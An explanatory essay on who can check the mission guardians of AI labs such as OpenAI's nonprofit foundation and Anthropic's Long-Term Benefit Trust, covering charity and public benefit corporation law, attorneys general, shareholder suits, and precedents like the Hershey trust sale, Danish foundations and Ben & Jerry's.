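# Who can check the mission guardians of AI labs: courts, attorneys general, regulators, shareholders and staff

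## Mission guardians and the question of who checks them

A mission guardian is a person or body legally charged with keeping a company to its stated mission, such as a nonprofit board or a group of trustees. Two leading AI developers have mission guardians. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a charitable foundation appoints the directors of the operating company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Both arrangements reflect a worry that directors who answer only to investors will put returns ahead of safety. But guardians, like anyone with final authority, can misuse it or fail to use it. A check here means a power to learn of, contest, reverse or punish a guardian's decision.

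### How an ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and oversees large decisions. Shareholders who dislike the result can vote the directors out, sue them, or sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, new capital costs more, and someone who wants a different board may buy the company. Many directors are paid partly in shares, so they also lose money when the price falls. Investors have even more control over young companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms take board seats in return for their money and often hold most of the votes, so that in practice the board answers to a handful of funds.

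Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. Suppose the board of a shipping company sells a warehouse at half its value to the chairman's brother. The board has broken its duty of loyalty, and because the company lost the money, the claim belongs to the company. But the directors who made the sale also decide whether the company sues. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, and any money the court awards goes to the company. Shareholders can do this because they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. A neighbour of the warehouse who objects to the sale does not have standing.

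Suppose the same board takes good advice and buys ten ships just before freight rates collapse. The loss is far larger than the loss on the warehouse, but shareholders who sued would almost certainly lose. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made on proper information, in good faith and with no personal interest in the outcome. Judges lack the expertise to run shipping companies, and directors who had to pay for every failed investment would never take risks. Courts therefore police directors' honesty and diligence much more than the wisdom of their decisions, which matters a good deal when the dispute is over whether an AI model was safe to release.

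### What changes when a company has a mission

All of these remedies belong to shareholders. Anthropic made this point when it announced its trust in 2023. Its argument rested on externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal imposes on people who are not party to it. A town downwind of a factory, for example, can't bargain with the company the way its customers and workers can over price or pay. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be larger than those of any earlier technology, including threats to humanity, and thought the laws that restrain other hazardous industries had not caught up with AI. On that view, directors who answer only to shareholders will tend to neglect the harms that matter most.

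Several legal forms limit shareholders' control. The oldest is the nonprofit, which may earn money but has no owners and must spend its earnings on its purpose rather than pay dividends. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its board, a public official fills that role. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit and most large American companies are incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

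A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. For example, if a water-bottling PBC names clean rivers as its benefit, its directors can build a treatment plant that no regulation requires, and a shareholder who would have preferred a dividend has a weak case against them. But the people who swim in the river have no vote and no claim. Anthropic, itself a PBC, has conceded that the form allows directors to weigh the public's interests without making them directly accountable to the public.

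Trusts are another way to guard a mission. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, say two grandchildren, who can go to court if the money disappears. A purpose trust instead serves a purpose, such as the upkeep of a garden. Nobody is automatically entitled to enforce it, so the founding document can name someone who may. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside counsel on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the right to hold the trustees to their purpose belongs to the company they help to oversee and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

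Taking the final say away from shareholders therefore does not give anyone else equivalent remedies. Humanity cannot vote out a trustee and has no shares to sell, and nobody can sue on its behalf unless an official or other representative has standing.

### The guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's guardian is the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, and can replace any of them at any time. Bret Taylor chairs the Foundation's board, which has eleven members. The three newest are David Vélez of Nubank, Robin Vince of BNY and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation added Vélez and Vince, who both head financial companies, in July 2026 and announced Christiano's appointment in September. Nine of the eleven, including chief executive Sam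 Altman, are also directors of the company. The other two, Christiano and Zico Kolter, attend its board meetings as non-voting observers. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that can require safety measures or halt a model's release. The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, it held 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion.

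Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that four of the Trust's five seats were filled on 21 October 2026. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. Trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company, and Anthropic requires them to have no financial stake in it. Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that it had completed its first sale of shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the securities regulator for that sale, describes two centres of power. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the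 directors. The seven founders, through a company that holds one special share, cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Some other AI labs are controlled in a more familiar way, by shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which runs its own AI laboratory, are listed companies whose shareholders elect the directors, with extra votes for the founders' shares. Fan and Nguyen did count a third start-up, Elon Musk's xAI, among those whose corporate structure reflected concerns about AI safety.

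### Two ways to fail a mission

A guardian can give way to investors or founders without being bribed. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left Anthropic's Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn reports no sign that Cuéllar had been lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to be. At OpenAI the pressure comes from overlapping boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so if they conclude that it has made a bad decision, they are faulting a board they belong to.

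Guardians may also have less power than their titles suggest. A trust entitled to fill a majority of board seats can lack a working majority while one of those seats is empty. In early October 2026, before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacancy on the Trust's side, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued more broadly that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The listing changed who was involved but did not settle this concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right,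 the trustees can resist the founders only while enough employees decline to side with the founders.

The opposite failure is a guardian who acts wrongly or foolishly in the mission's name. Trustees who are independent of investors can also block a useful and safe product out of excessive caution, dismiss a good chief executive on thin evidence, or fill vacancies with their friends. A mission as broad as benefiting all humanity can be used to justify almost any of this. Good faith does not help much, since a sincere guardian with poor judgment can do as much damage as a cynical one and is harder to argue with.

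OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell which failure has occurred. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave, in a letter telling the directors they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. Altman was back within days, and by August 2026 only one member of that board, Adam D'Angelo, still had a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. Perhaps the board blundered and the staff saved the company, which would be a reason to want stronger checks on guardians. Or perhaps the board did its job and lost to employees and investors with a great deal of money at stake, which would be a reason to strengthen the guardians themselves.

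Letting shareholders overrule mission guardians conflicts with protecting those guardians from shareholder pressure. Morley and colleagues describe "a kind of failsafe", a clause that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Shareholders could use it to rescue the company from trustees with poor judgment, but they could also use it to remove sensible trustees, and would be most tempted to do so when the trustees' caution was costing them most. The designers tried to reduce this problem by making the required majority grow over time, which also makes bad trustees harder to correct. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and never shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This rule protects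 prudent and foolish directors alike from angry investors.

### Four questions, and an invented case

The value of a check on a mission guardian depends on whether the checker knows what the guardian decided, is allowed to act, can change the outcome, and wants the mission kept. The last condition is easy to forget because a power to overrule guardians looks like a safeguard no matter who holds it.

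Imagine that an AI company controlled by a nonprofit has finished a new model. Its safety staff report that the model gives real help with dangerous biology in one test out of fifty, and they ask for three more months to fix the problem. A rival plans to launch within weeks. The company's directors, most of whom also sit on the nonprofit's board, listen to both sides for an afternoon and approve the release.

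At first only insiders know about the quarrel. Outsiders see a new product and perhaps a safety document. When Christiano joined OpenAI's Foundation, he wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*), but they can't verify an overruled objection until someone reveals it. Guardians have better access to information. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the chair of OpenAI's SSC may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information that its directors regularly get. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customer confidentiality. That right is less useful to a trustee who doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

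The staff who know most have the least legal power. They can protest, warn outsiders or resign, but working on a model does not give them standing to sue over the mission. A committee like OpenAI's SSC could stop the release, and a body like Anthropic's Trust could remove directors it had elected. Shareholders could attempt a derivative suit, but the directors heard the evidence and had no private interest in the result, so to a court this will look more like the ten ships than the warehouse. The attorney general could act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and would have a better case if the company had accepted OpenAI's rule about safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, regards that rule as the most important concession the attorneys general won, partly because of what it forbids directors to consider. If the minutes show that the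 board counted the revenue it would lose to the rival, the board has broken the rule. But the rule governs the directors' reasons, and a well-advised board can usually find acceptable ones. A director might argue, for example, that the rival is careless and that humanity is safer with the careful company in front.

How much anyone can change depends on timing. Before the launch, a halt would delay the release by three months. Afterwards, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it, but cannot undo what users have already learned from it. A company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. A court judgment two years later might punish the directors or remove them from the board, but it would come too late to affect this release and would matter mainly as a deterrent to the next board.

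The checkers also have motives of their own. Many shareholders would have voted for the launch themselves. The safety staff want the lab to keep to its mission as they understand it, but they may also own shares. An attorney general is an elected official who may care about humanity, but also about local consumers, local jobs and the next election. The safety staff might also be mistaken, because one failure in fifty could be catastrophic or trivial, depending on what the model gave away and to whom. A committee that always sided with them would stop some disastrous releases and some that would have done only good.

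## Before AI labs: who could enforce a charity's or a benefit corporation's purpose

Charities had mission guardians long before AI labs did. Suppose a widow leaves her fortune to a school for the poor children of her county, and its directors spend half of it on a golf course. The widow is no longer alive to object. No particular child had a right to a place at the school, so no child can claim that the directors took something from her. And if every resident of the county could sue, the school might spend the rest of the money defending itself in court.

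English law made the attorney general, the Crown's chief lawyer, responsible for enforcing charities' purposes, with the power to sue on behalf of the public. American states gave the same task to their own attorneys general, whom voters in most states now elect.

### What an attorney general can do

California's attorney general supervises well over 100,000 organisations that hold charitable assets, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the California Attorney General* (Bonta, Ibanez and colleagues, 2022), filed with the state's supreme court. The attorney general must ensure that these organisations keep to the purposes in their founding documents. Under the California Corporations Code's *Examination by Attorney General* (2005), the office can at any time, and without a complaint, examine a corporation that holds assets in charitable trust, and can sue whoever is responsible for a failure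 to keep to its purposes.

The plaintiff in such a suit can ask for an injunction, a court order that would stop the golf course before the builders arrive, and for damages, which would make the directors repay what the charity lost. If a director sold the charity the land for the course, a judge can make him hand over his profit. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Guerrero (2023), writing for the supreme court, listed the grounds on which a judge may remove a charity's director: fraud or dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or discretion, and breach of a director's legal duties. The judge may also bar the director from re-election for a time.

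A school's directors break no duty by building a library when the attorney general would have built a laboratory, and these powers do not let the office overrule such a choice. The attorney general has to show that directors were disloyal or careless, or that they abandoned the charity's purpose. Abandonment is easy to show when money meant for a school pays for a golf course, but much harder when the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity.

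Few people exercise these powers. Lott, Boris and colleagues surveyed the state offices that oversee charities in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 staff, including support staff, in 48 states and other jurisdictions (*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, 2016). In 31% of the jurisdictions, there was less than one full-time post, and only 19% had ten or more. California alone had about 280 registered charities for each of the 355 staff, and those charities reported more than $854 billion in assets in 2019.

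An office of that size will struggle to find out what charities are doing. Only 43% of the jurisdictions required a charity to notify the attorney general of a merger, and only 33% required notice of a sale of assets. Much of the offices' effort goes into fundraising abuses. 62% of them named these as a common area of enforcement, while 36% named governance. They also prefer letters and settlements to trials. But Lott and colleagues did not measure how much enforcement each office did, so we can't tell from their figures whether small offices let more wrongdoing pass.

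An attorney general with a small charities unit can still bring a big case. Most attorneys general borrow lawyers from other divisions, such as consumer protection and antitrust, and a dispute over a famous institution will attract more of them than one over a county school. The shortage of staff probably matters most for misconduct that the press never reports, such as a lab's guardians quietly overlooking a safety problem.

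Some attorneys general will know about a problem and prefer not to pursue it. Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court Review December 2022* (2022) quotes a California appeal court as saying that "political concerns" may discourage them from investigating "respectable trustees and corporate officers". The directors of a large charity tend to be people whose goodwill an elected official would want.

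### Insiders, donors and relators

The law therefore lets a few other people sue. In California, they include the charity's directors and officers, and its members if it has any, according to FindLaw's text of the state code, current to January 2026. The list does not include ordinary donors, who no longer have a claim to the money they gave. But a donor who kept an interest in the gift can sue, for example if she gave land on condition that it return to her family if the school closes.

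Directors were suing before the legislature wrote this list. In a 1964 California Supreme Court case, a minority of the trustees of an osteopathic college tried to stop the majority from diverting its assets. The attorney general had looked at the plan, found nothing in it against the public interest, and refused to lend his authority to the suit. The court let the trustees sue without him. It reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of a breach, or may be too busy to act on anything short of a serious public harm. It also reasoned that trustees know what is going on and are too few to burden a charity with many lawsuits.

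An insider who sues may lose her position and, with it, the right to continue the case, as happened to Debra Turner. She sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a charity that her late partner had created. The foundation was due to receive whatever his estate did not pay to others. His disinherited son was preparing to contest the estate, and one of Turner's fellow directors, who was also the estate's trustee, settled with him at a cost of $15 million including taxes. Turner alone had opposed a settlement. In May 2017 she sued the four other directors for self-dealing and breach of trust, and asked the court to remove them. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, and nobody nominated her. Two courts then threw out her claims because she was no longer a director.

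The supreme court reversed the lower courts in 2023. Guerrero read the statute as requiring a plaintiff to be a director when she sues, even if she later loses her seat. Otherwise any board could end a suit by voting the plaintiff out. The attorney general's office sided with Turner on this point because it depends on insiders to notice problems that it cannot. But after six years, Turner had won only the right to continue her suit.

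If a charity controls a lab, only a dissenting director or officer of the charity could use this route. Engineers and safety researchers at the operating company do not qualify. California's rules were also written for its own nonprofit corporations, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a dissenting director there could not assume the same protection.

California's attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue in the name of the people of the state. Anyone may apply by submitting a draft complaint, a sworn statement of facts and an argument for bringing the case in the people's name, and the proposed defendant may respond. If the attorney general agrees, the relator runs the case under supervision. Bonta and colleagues explain that the office can rewrite the complaint, must be told of every step, and may take over or drop the case at any time.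 A relator can bring facts and perhaps money that the office lacks, but can't do much if the attorney general doesn't want the case pursued.

### Delaware's balancing duty

A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders, so its law differs from charity law. (California calls its usual form of charity a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", but that form has no shareholders and pays no dividends.) Delaware created its version in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to. The rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the state's corporation law.

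Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people affected and the benefit in the charter. An ordinary company's directors could spend money on clean rivers only if they thought this would eventually profit the shareholders, perhaps because it would win customers. A PBC's directors can do so without expecting shareholders to profit, but the section doesn't say how much weight to give each interest. If the water-bottling company has $10 million to spare, its board could claim to have struck a balance whether it put $9 million into dividends and $1 million into the river or the reverse.

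Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director does not owe "any duty to any person on account of any interest" in the public benefit. The people the public benefit is meant to serve therefore can't sue directors for failing to balance it with other interests, and neither can people the company harms. The PBC sections also give the attorney general no role in enforcing that balance, so an attorney general needs some other basis for overseeing a PBC, such as its control by a charity.

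The same subsection protects the directors against shareholders. It deems a director to have satisfied her duties if her balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, call this a statutory business judgment rule. The last condition rules out very few decisions, because Delaware judges read it as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets practically nothing in return. The directors in the invented case, who heard their safety staff for an afternoon and then released the model, would probably meet these conditions.

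Section 365(c) adds two further protections. First, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. A director who owns shares in an AI company may therefore still count as disinterested when she weighs the launch of a new model against the public's safety, even if the launch would sharply raise the value of her shares. Second, if directors without a conflict fail to balance at all, their failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith in deciding whether they owe damages, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Companies may exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, and most do. A director who never considered the public's interests might therefore lose in court but owe no damages.

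At least once every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### The ownership threshold

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 excludes most of them. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

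The difference is large for a valuable company. In a private company worth $10 billion, 2% is $200 million of stock, which in practice only founders, large funds and perhaps a group of early employees could hold. If the company lists at the same value, $2 million of stock is enough, or one share in every 5,000. The $2 million threshold is lower than the 2% one when a company is worth more than $100 million. Anthropic is a PBC, so its shareholders can use the $2 million threshold for as long as its shares are listed on a national exchange.

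The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) permitted shareholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit to enforce the balance, so one could argue that a smaller shareholder might bring some other kind of suit. The legislature rewrote the section in 2020, and the threshold now applies to every kind of suit. Shareholders who meet it must also satisfy the ordinary conditions for a derivative suit if they bring one.

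Under section 367, a shareholder who thinks the bottling company spends too little on the river may sue, and so may one who thinks it spends too much. The second kind of shareholder is probably more common, since a fund with $200 million in a company usually invested it to make more money. Other states have a comparable arrangement. The Massachusetts General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding*, for instance, allows only one special kind of lawsuit to enforce a benefit corporation's purpose.

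### A first ruling, about price

No court appears to have decided a suit under section 367. The nearest case is a 29 July 2026 decision by Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. WSGR's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes it as the first to address the duties of a PBC's directors.

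The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. At the start of 2025 it was short of cash and about to break the terms of its loans. Two funds already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares. They offered $20 million, on condition that they could convert the debt into stock at $2.25 a share, which would leave them with almost 85% of the company. MPower had sold shares at $15.50 each in 2021. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had objected in writing and asked for a vote, but they never got one.

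Shareholders sued the committee for not searching hard enough for a better offer. In an ordinary company, they would have relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, developed by Delaware's courts in the 1980s, which requires directors who sell control of a company to try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, held that this duty can't bind a PBC's directors, since they have to consider more than price. He left open whether judges might still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an everyday decision, by asking whether the directors had at least balanced those considerations reasonably.

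Cook did not need to answer, because he dismissed the shareholders' case under section 365(b). They conceded that the committee was independent. Cook ruled that to show it was uninformed, they had to allege that it had failed to inform itself about all three of the interests it had to balance, and their complaint dealt only with the price. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they had left this out of the complaint. They had also never used their right to ask for the company's records, which might have shown whether it had.

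The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the shares, far above the threshold, but nobody raised section 367 or asked whether the deal was good for the students. The company's mission came up only as a reason investors could not insist on the best price. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) points out that MPower won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance. The company therefore did not have to prove that its directors had balanced anything.

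After this ruling, a shareholder who wanted to defend a mission would first ask for the board's minutes, then allege in detail what the directors had failed to find out about the people their decision affected. If the minutes showed that the directors had never asked, she would have the beginnings of a case. But lawyers are already telling boards to record that they considered all three interests, and a judge who sees only the minutes will have trouble telling whether the directors really deliberated or counsel drafted a paragraph for them. The suit would also be slow. Cook ruled sixteen months after MPower signed the deal, and he had refused the plaintiffs' request to speed up the case.

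### The Hershey sale

When a charity controls a company, the attorney general's powers over the charity can determine what happens to the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on this when they bargained with OpenAI over its restructuring. The best-known earlier test involved Hershey, the chocolate company controlled by a charitable trust.

Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company and built a town around its Pennsylvania factory, left his fortune to a trust for a school for orphans. In 2002 the trust still held about 31% of the company's shares and, because some of them carried extra votes, about 77% of the voting power. When news broke that July that the trustees wanted to sell, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The trustees wanted to diversify, as most advisers would tell a charity with so much of its wealth in one company to do, because a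 long slump in the chocolate business would hurt the school.

Workers, residents and former pupils campaigned against the sale, fearing that a buyer might close the factory or move the headquarters. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked the local court that supervises trusts to stop the trustees, arguing that a sale would harm the community. The court granted a preliminary injunction in early September, and an appeal court upheld it. The trustees had a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, but they gave up the sale within days, and the shares fell back to $65. Most of the trustees left the board before the end of the year, in a reorganisation sought by the attorney general's office. The legislature also changed the law so that trustees in this position must consider how a sale would affect the community and notify the attorney general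 in advance.

This check was fast and powerful. Fisher learned of the plan from the news and within about two months had stopped the sale of one of the country's most famous companies, though this doesn't show that he was protecting the charity.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, argued that he was not. They carried out an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The method uses how a company's shares normally move with the market to predict what they would have returned around the announcement without the news. The actual return minus the prediction is the abnormal return. If the market falls by 2%, for example, and a share that usually follows it one for one rises by 10%, the abnormal return is 12%. For Hershey, they found an abnormal return of more than 25% when the sale became public and of nearly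 minus 12% when the trustees called it off.

They took the first figure as a sign that the company was worth far more under other owners than under the trust. The difference was an agency cost, a loss that arises because the people who manage property do not own it and so do not bear the consequences. They estimated that by blocking the sale, Fisher had left the charity with roughly $850 million in agency costs and deprived the shareholders as a whole of about $2.7 billion. The charity also stayed dangerously dependent on one company. On this view, an attorney general concerned only with needy children should have welcomed the sale, or at least allowed it. But Fisher wanted to be governor, and the people of Hershey voted. The trust's potential pupils were too young to vote, and many lived outside Pennsylvania.

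In Fisher's defence, buyers sometimes pay more for a company because they plan to cut jobs, or to merge it with a competitor and raise prices, so part of the shareholders' gain might have come at the expense of workers or customers. The school was also already extraordinarily rich for its size, so it isn't obvious how many more children another $850 million would have helped, or how soon. Milton Hershey had cared about the town as well as the school. And because a sale could not be undone, it was reasonable for a court to pause it while the parties argued.

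Klick and Sitkoff have a good answer to at least some of this. If the school had more money than it could use, the trustees could have asked a court to let them help more children, and someone who wants to subsidise a town's jobs can propose a tax for it instead of using an orphans' endowment. Still, their figures can't settle the dispute, because it turns on what the trust was for. If it existed only for the school, Fisher probably did it a disservice. If it also had some responsibility to the town, he may have been right, whatever he hoped to gain at the polls. (He lost the election that November.)

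The same doubt applies to any attorney general who polices an AI lab. The attorney general answers to the state's voters, but a mission to benefit humanity covers mostly people who live elsewhere, many of them not yet born. The two groups will often want the same thing, though they may not when a safer decision would make the state lose a headquarters or a great deal of tax revenue.

### Denmark's supervised foundations

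Denmark has far more experience of charities and similar bodies that own companies. Foundations control some of its largest businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Such a foundation has no owners. Its board must follow the founder's charter, which usually requires it to look after the company and often to give money to good causes.

A government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises most of these foundations. It can demand information, order an investigation, and remove board members who break the law or the charter. A board needs the agency's approval to change the charter or to make unusual transactions that might endanger the foundation's purpose. The agency checks whether boards follow the law and the charter, but it doesn't review their business decisions. If Hershey had been Danish, it would have dealt with permanent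 officials who weren't running for office. They might have been less responsive to the town's fears, and they might also have acted more slowly.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that listed companies under foundation control did no worse than other listed Danish companies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. These results would be surprising if companies needed profit-seeking owners to keep them efficient.

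It is harder to say how much the supervision contributed. Founders tend to leave healthy companies to foundations, so these businesses may already have been unusually sound, and the studies did not compare supervised foundations with unsupervised ones. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compared foundations with one another and found that companies performed better where there was more distance between the foundation and the company's management, for instance where fewer people sat on both boards. The paper suggests that distance helps a foundation's board judge the company objectively. OpenAI has very little of this distance, because its two boards largely overlap.

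The Danish results are also about business performance. A brewery that is still solvent after a century has done most of what its founder wanted, but an AI company could be just as durable and profitable while neglecting everyone else's safety.

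## 2015 to 2023: the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic built in

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a charity to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit, and announced that donors had pledged $1 billion. The donors received no shares or votes. The directors ran the laboratory and chose their own successors.

### A board that nobody inside could remove

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They created a company, OpenAI LP, which could raise money from investors and give employees a share of the proceeds, and they put the nonprofit's board in control of it. They also capped investors' profits. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that hardly any company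 has.

Other rules were meant to keep the new money from influencing the board. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. The company's operating agreement later advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play once AI could outperform people at most work.

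The warning also made it harder for investors to sue the directors for putting safety ahead of profit, because they had agreed to that when they invested. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more by 2023, but still had no seat on the board.

Nobody inside OpenAI could therefore dismiss the board. A majority of the directors could remove a colleague, which gave some protection against one rogue director but none against a rogue majority. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe guardians in this position as "agents without principals" and call them fully insulated, meaning that investors have no formal power to remove them.

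The directors were not equally well informed, either. Fan and Nguyen list six directors as of November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also worked for the company, and the other three depended heavily on them to learn what it was doing.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued over a breach of charity law, but not over an honest mistake about safety. Investors and employees could also stop supplying money and work, and their threats to do so forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back after it dismissed him in November 2023.

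### DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

OpenAI's founders could write these rules because nobody owned OpenAI. DeepMind's founders asked for something similar after selling their London laboratory to Google in 2014. They wanted an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks after several years. Because Google owned the laboratory, the founders had no way to make the company agree, short of resigning.

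When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever ran the operations and finances, but these directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter believe Ben & Jerry's was the only company before OpenAI and Anthropic to let self-appointed guardians override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with the investors' interests.

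Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest, and an activist investor intervened. In 2022, before the licence had run out, Unilever gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Three years later, Unilever spun off its ice cream business.

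Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when mission guardians cost investors a great deal and also set back their own cause. Most critics worry instead that guardians will give in to investors.

It is harder to say how much they cost. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, but Unilever also made an unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business in that period. The outcome also suggests that full insulation is less complete than it sounds, since Unilever could not dismiss the independent directors but found a way around them within about a year. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.)

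### Anthropic's Trust as it stood in 2023

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI. In 2021, they wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for their first large fundraising. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime they had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic published the resulting Trust in September 2023.

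The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only the Trust may hold. In 2023 these shares carried almost no claim on profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then a second, and finally a third, giving them a majority. Anthropic phased in this power so that it could correct mistakes in an untried structure while the company was still small. It created the Class T shares at the close of its Series C fundraising round, and at the same time gave investors in that round and later ones the right to elect a director.

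In the last step, the trustees would gain the right to the third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader's comment on Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) quotes this rule. Investment came in quickly, and the trustees gained the right in November 2024.

Anthropic's trustees were slow to use their power to elect directors. They were supposed to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024, when it named the software executive Jay Kreps. It announced a majority of Trust-appointed directors only in April 2026, about seventeen months after the trustees became entitled to one. Until then, the trustees had less influence than the rules allowed, though not because stockholders had taken any away.

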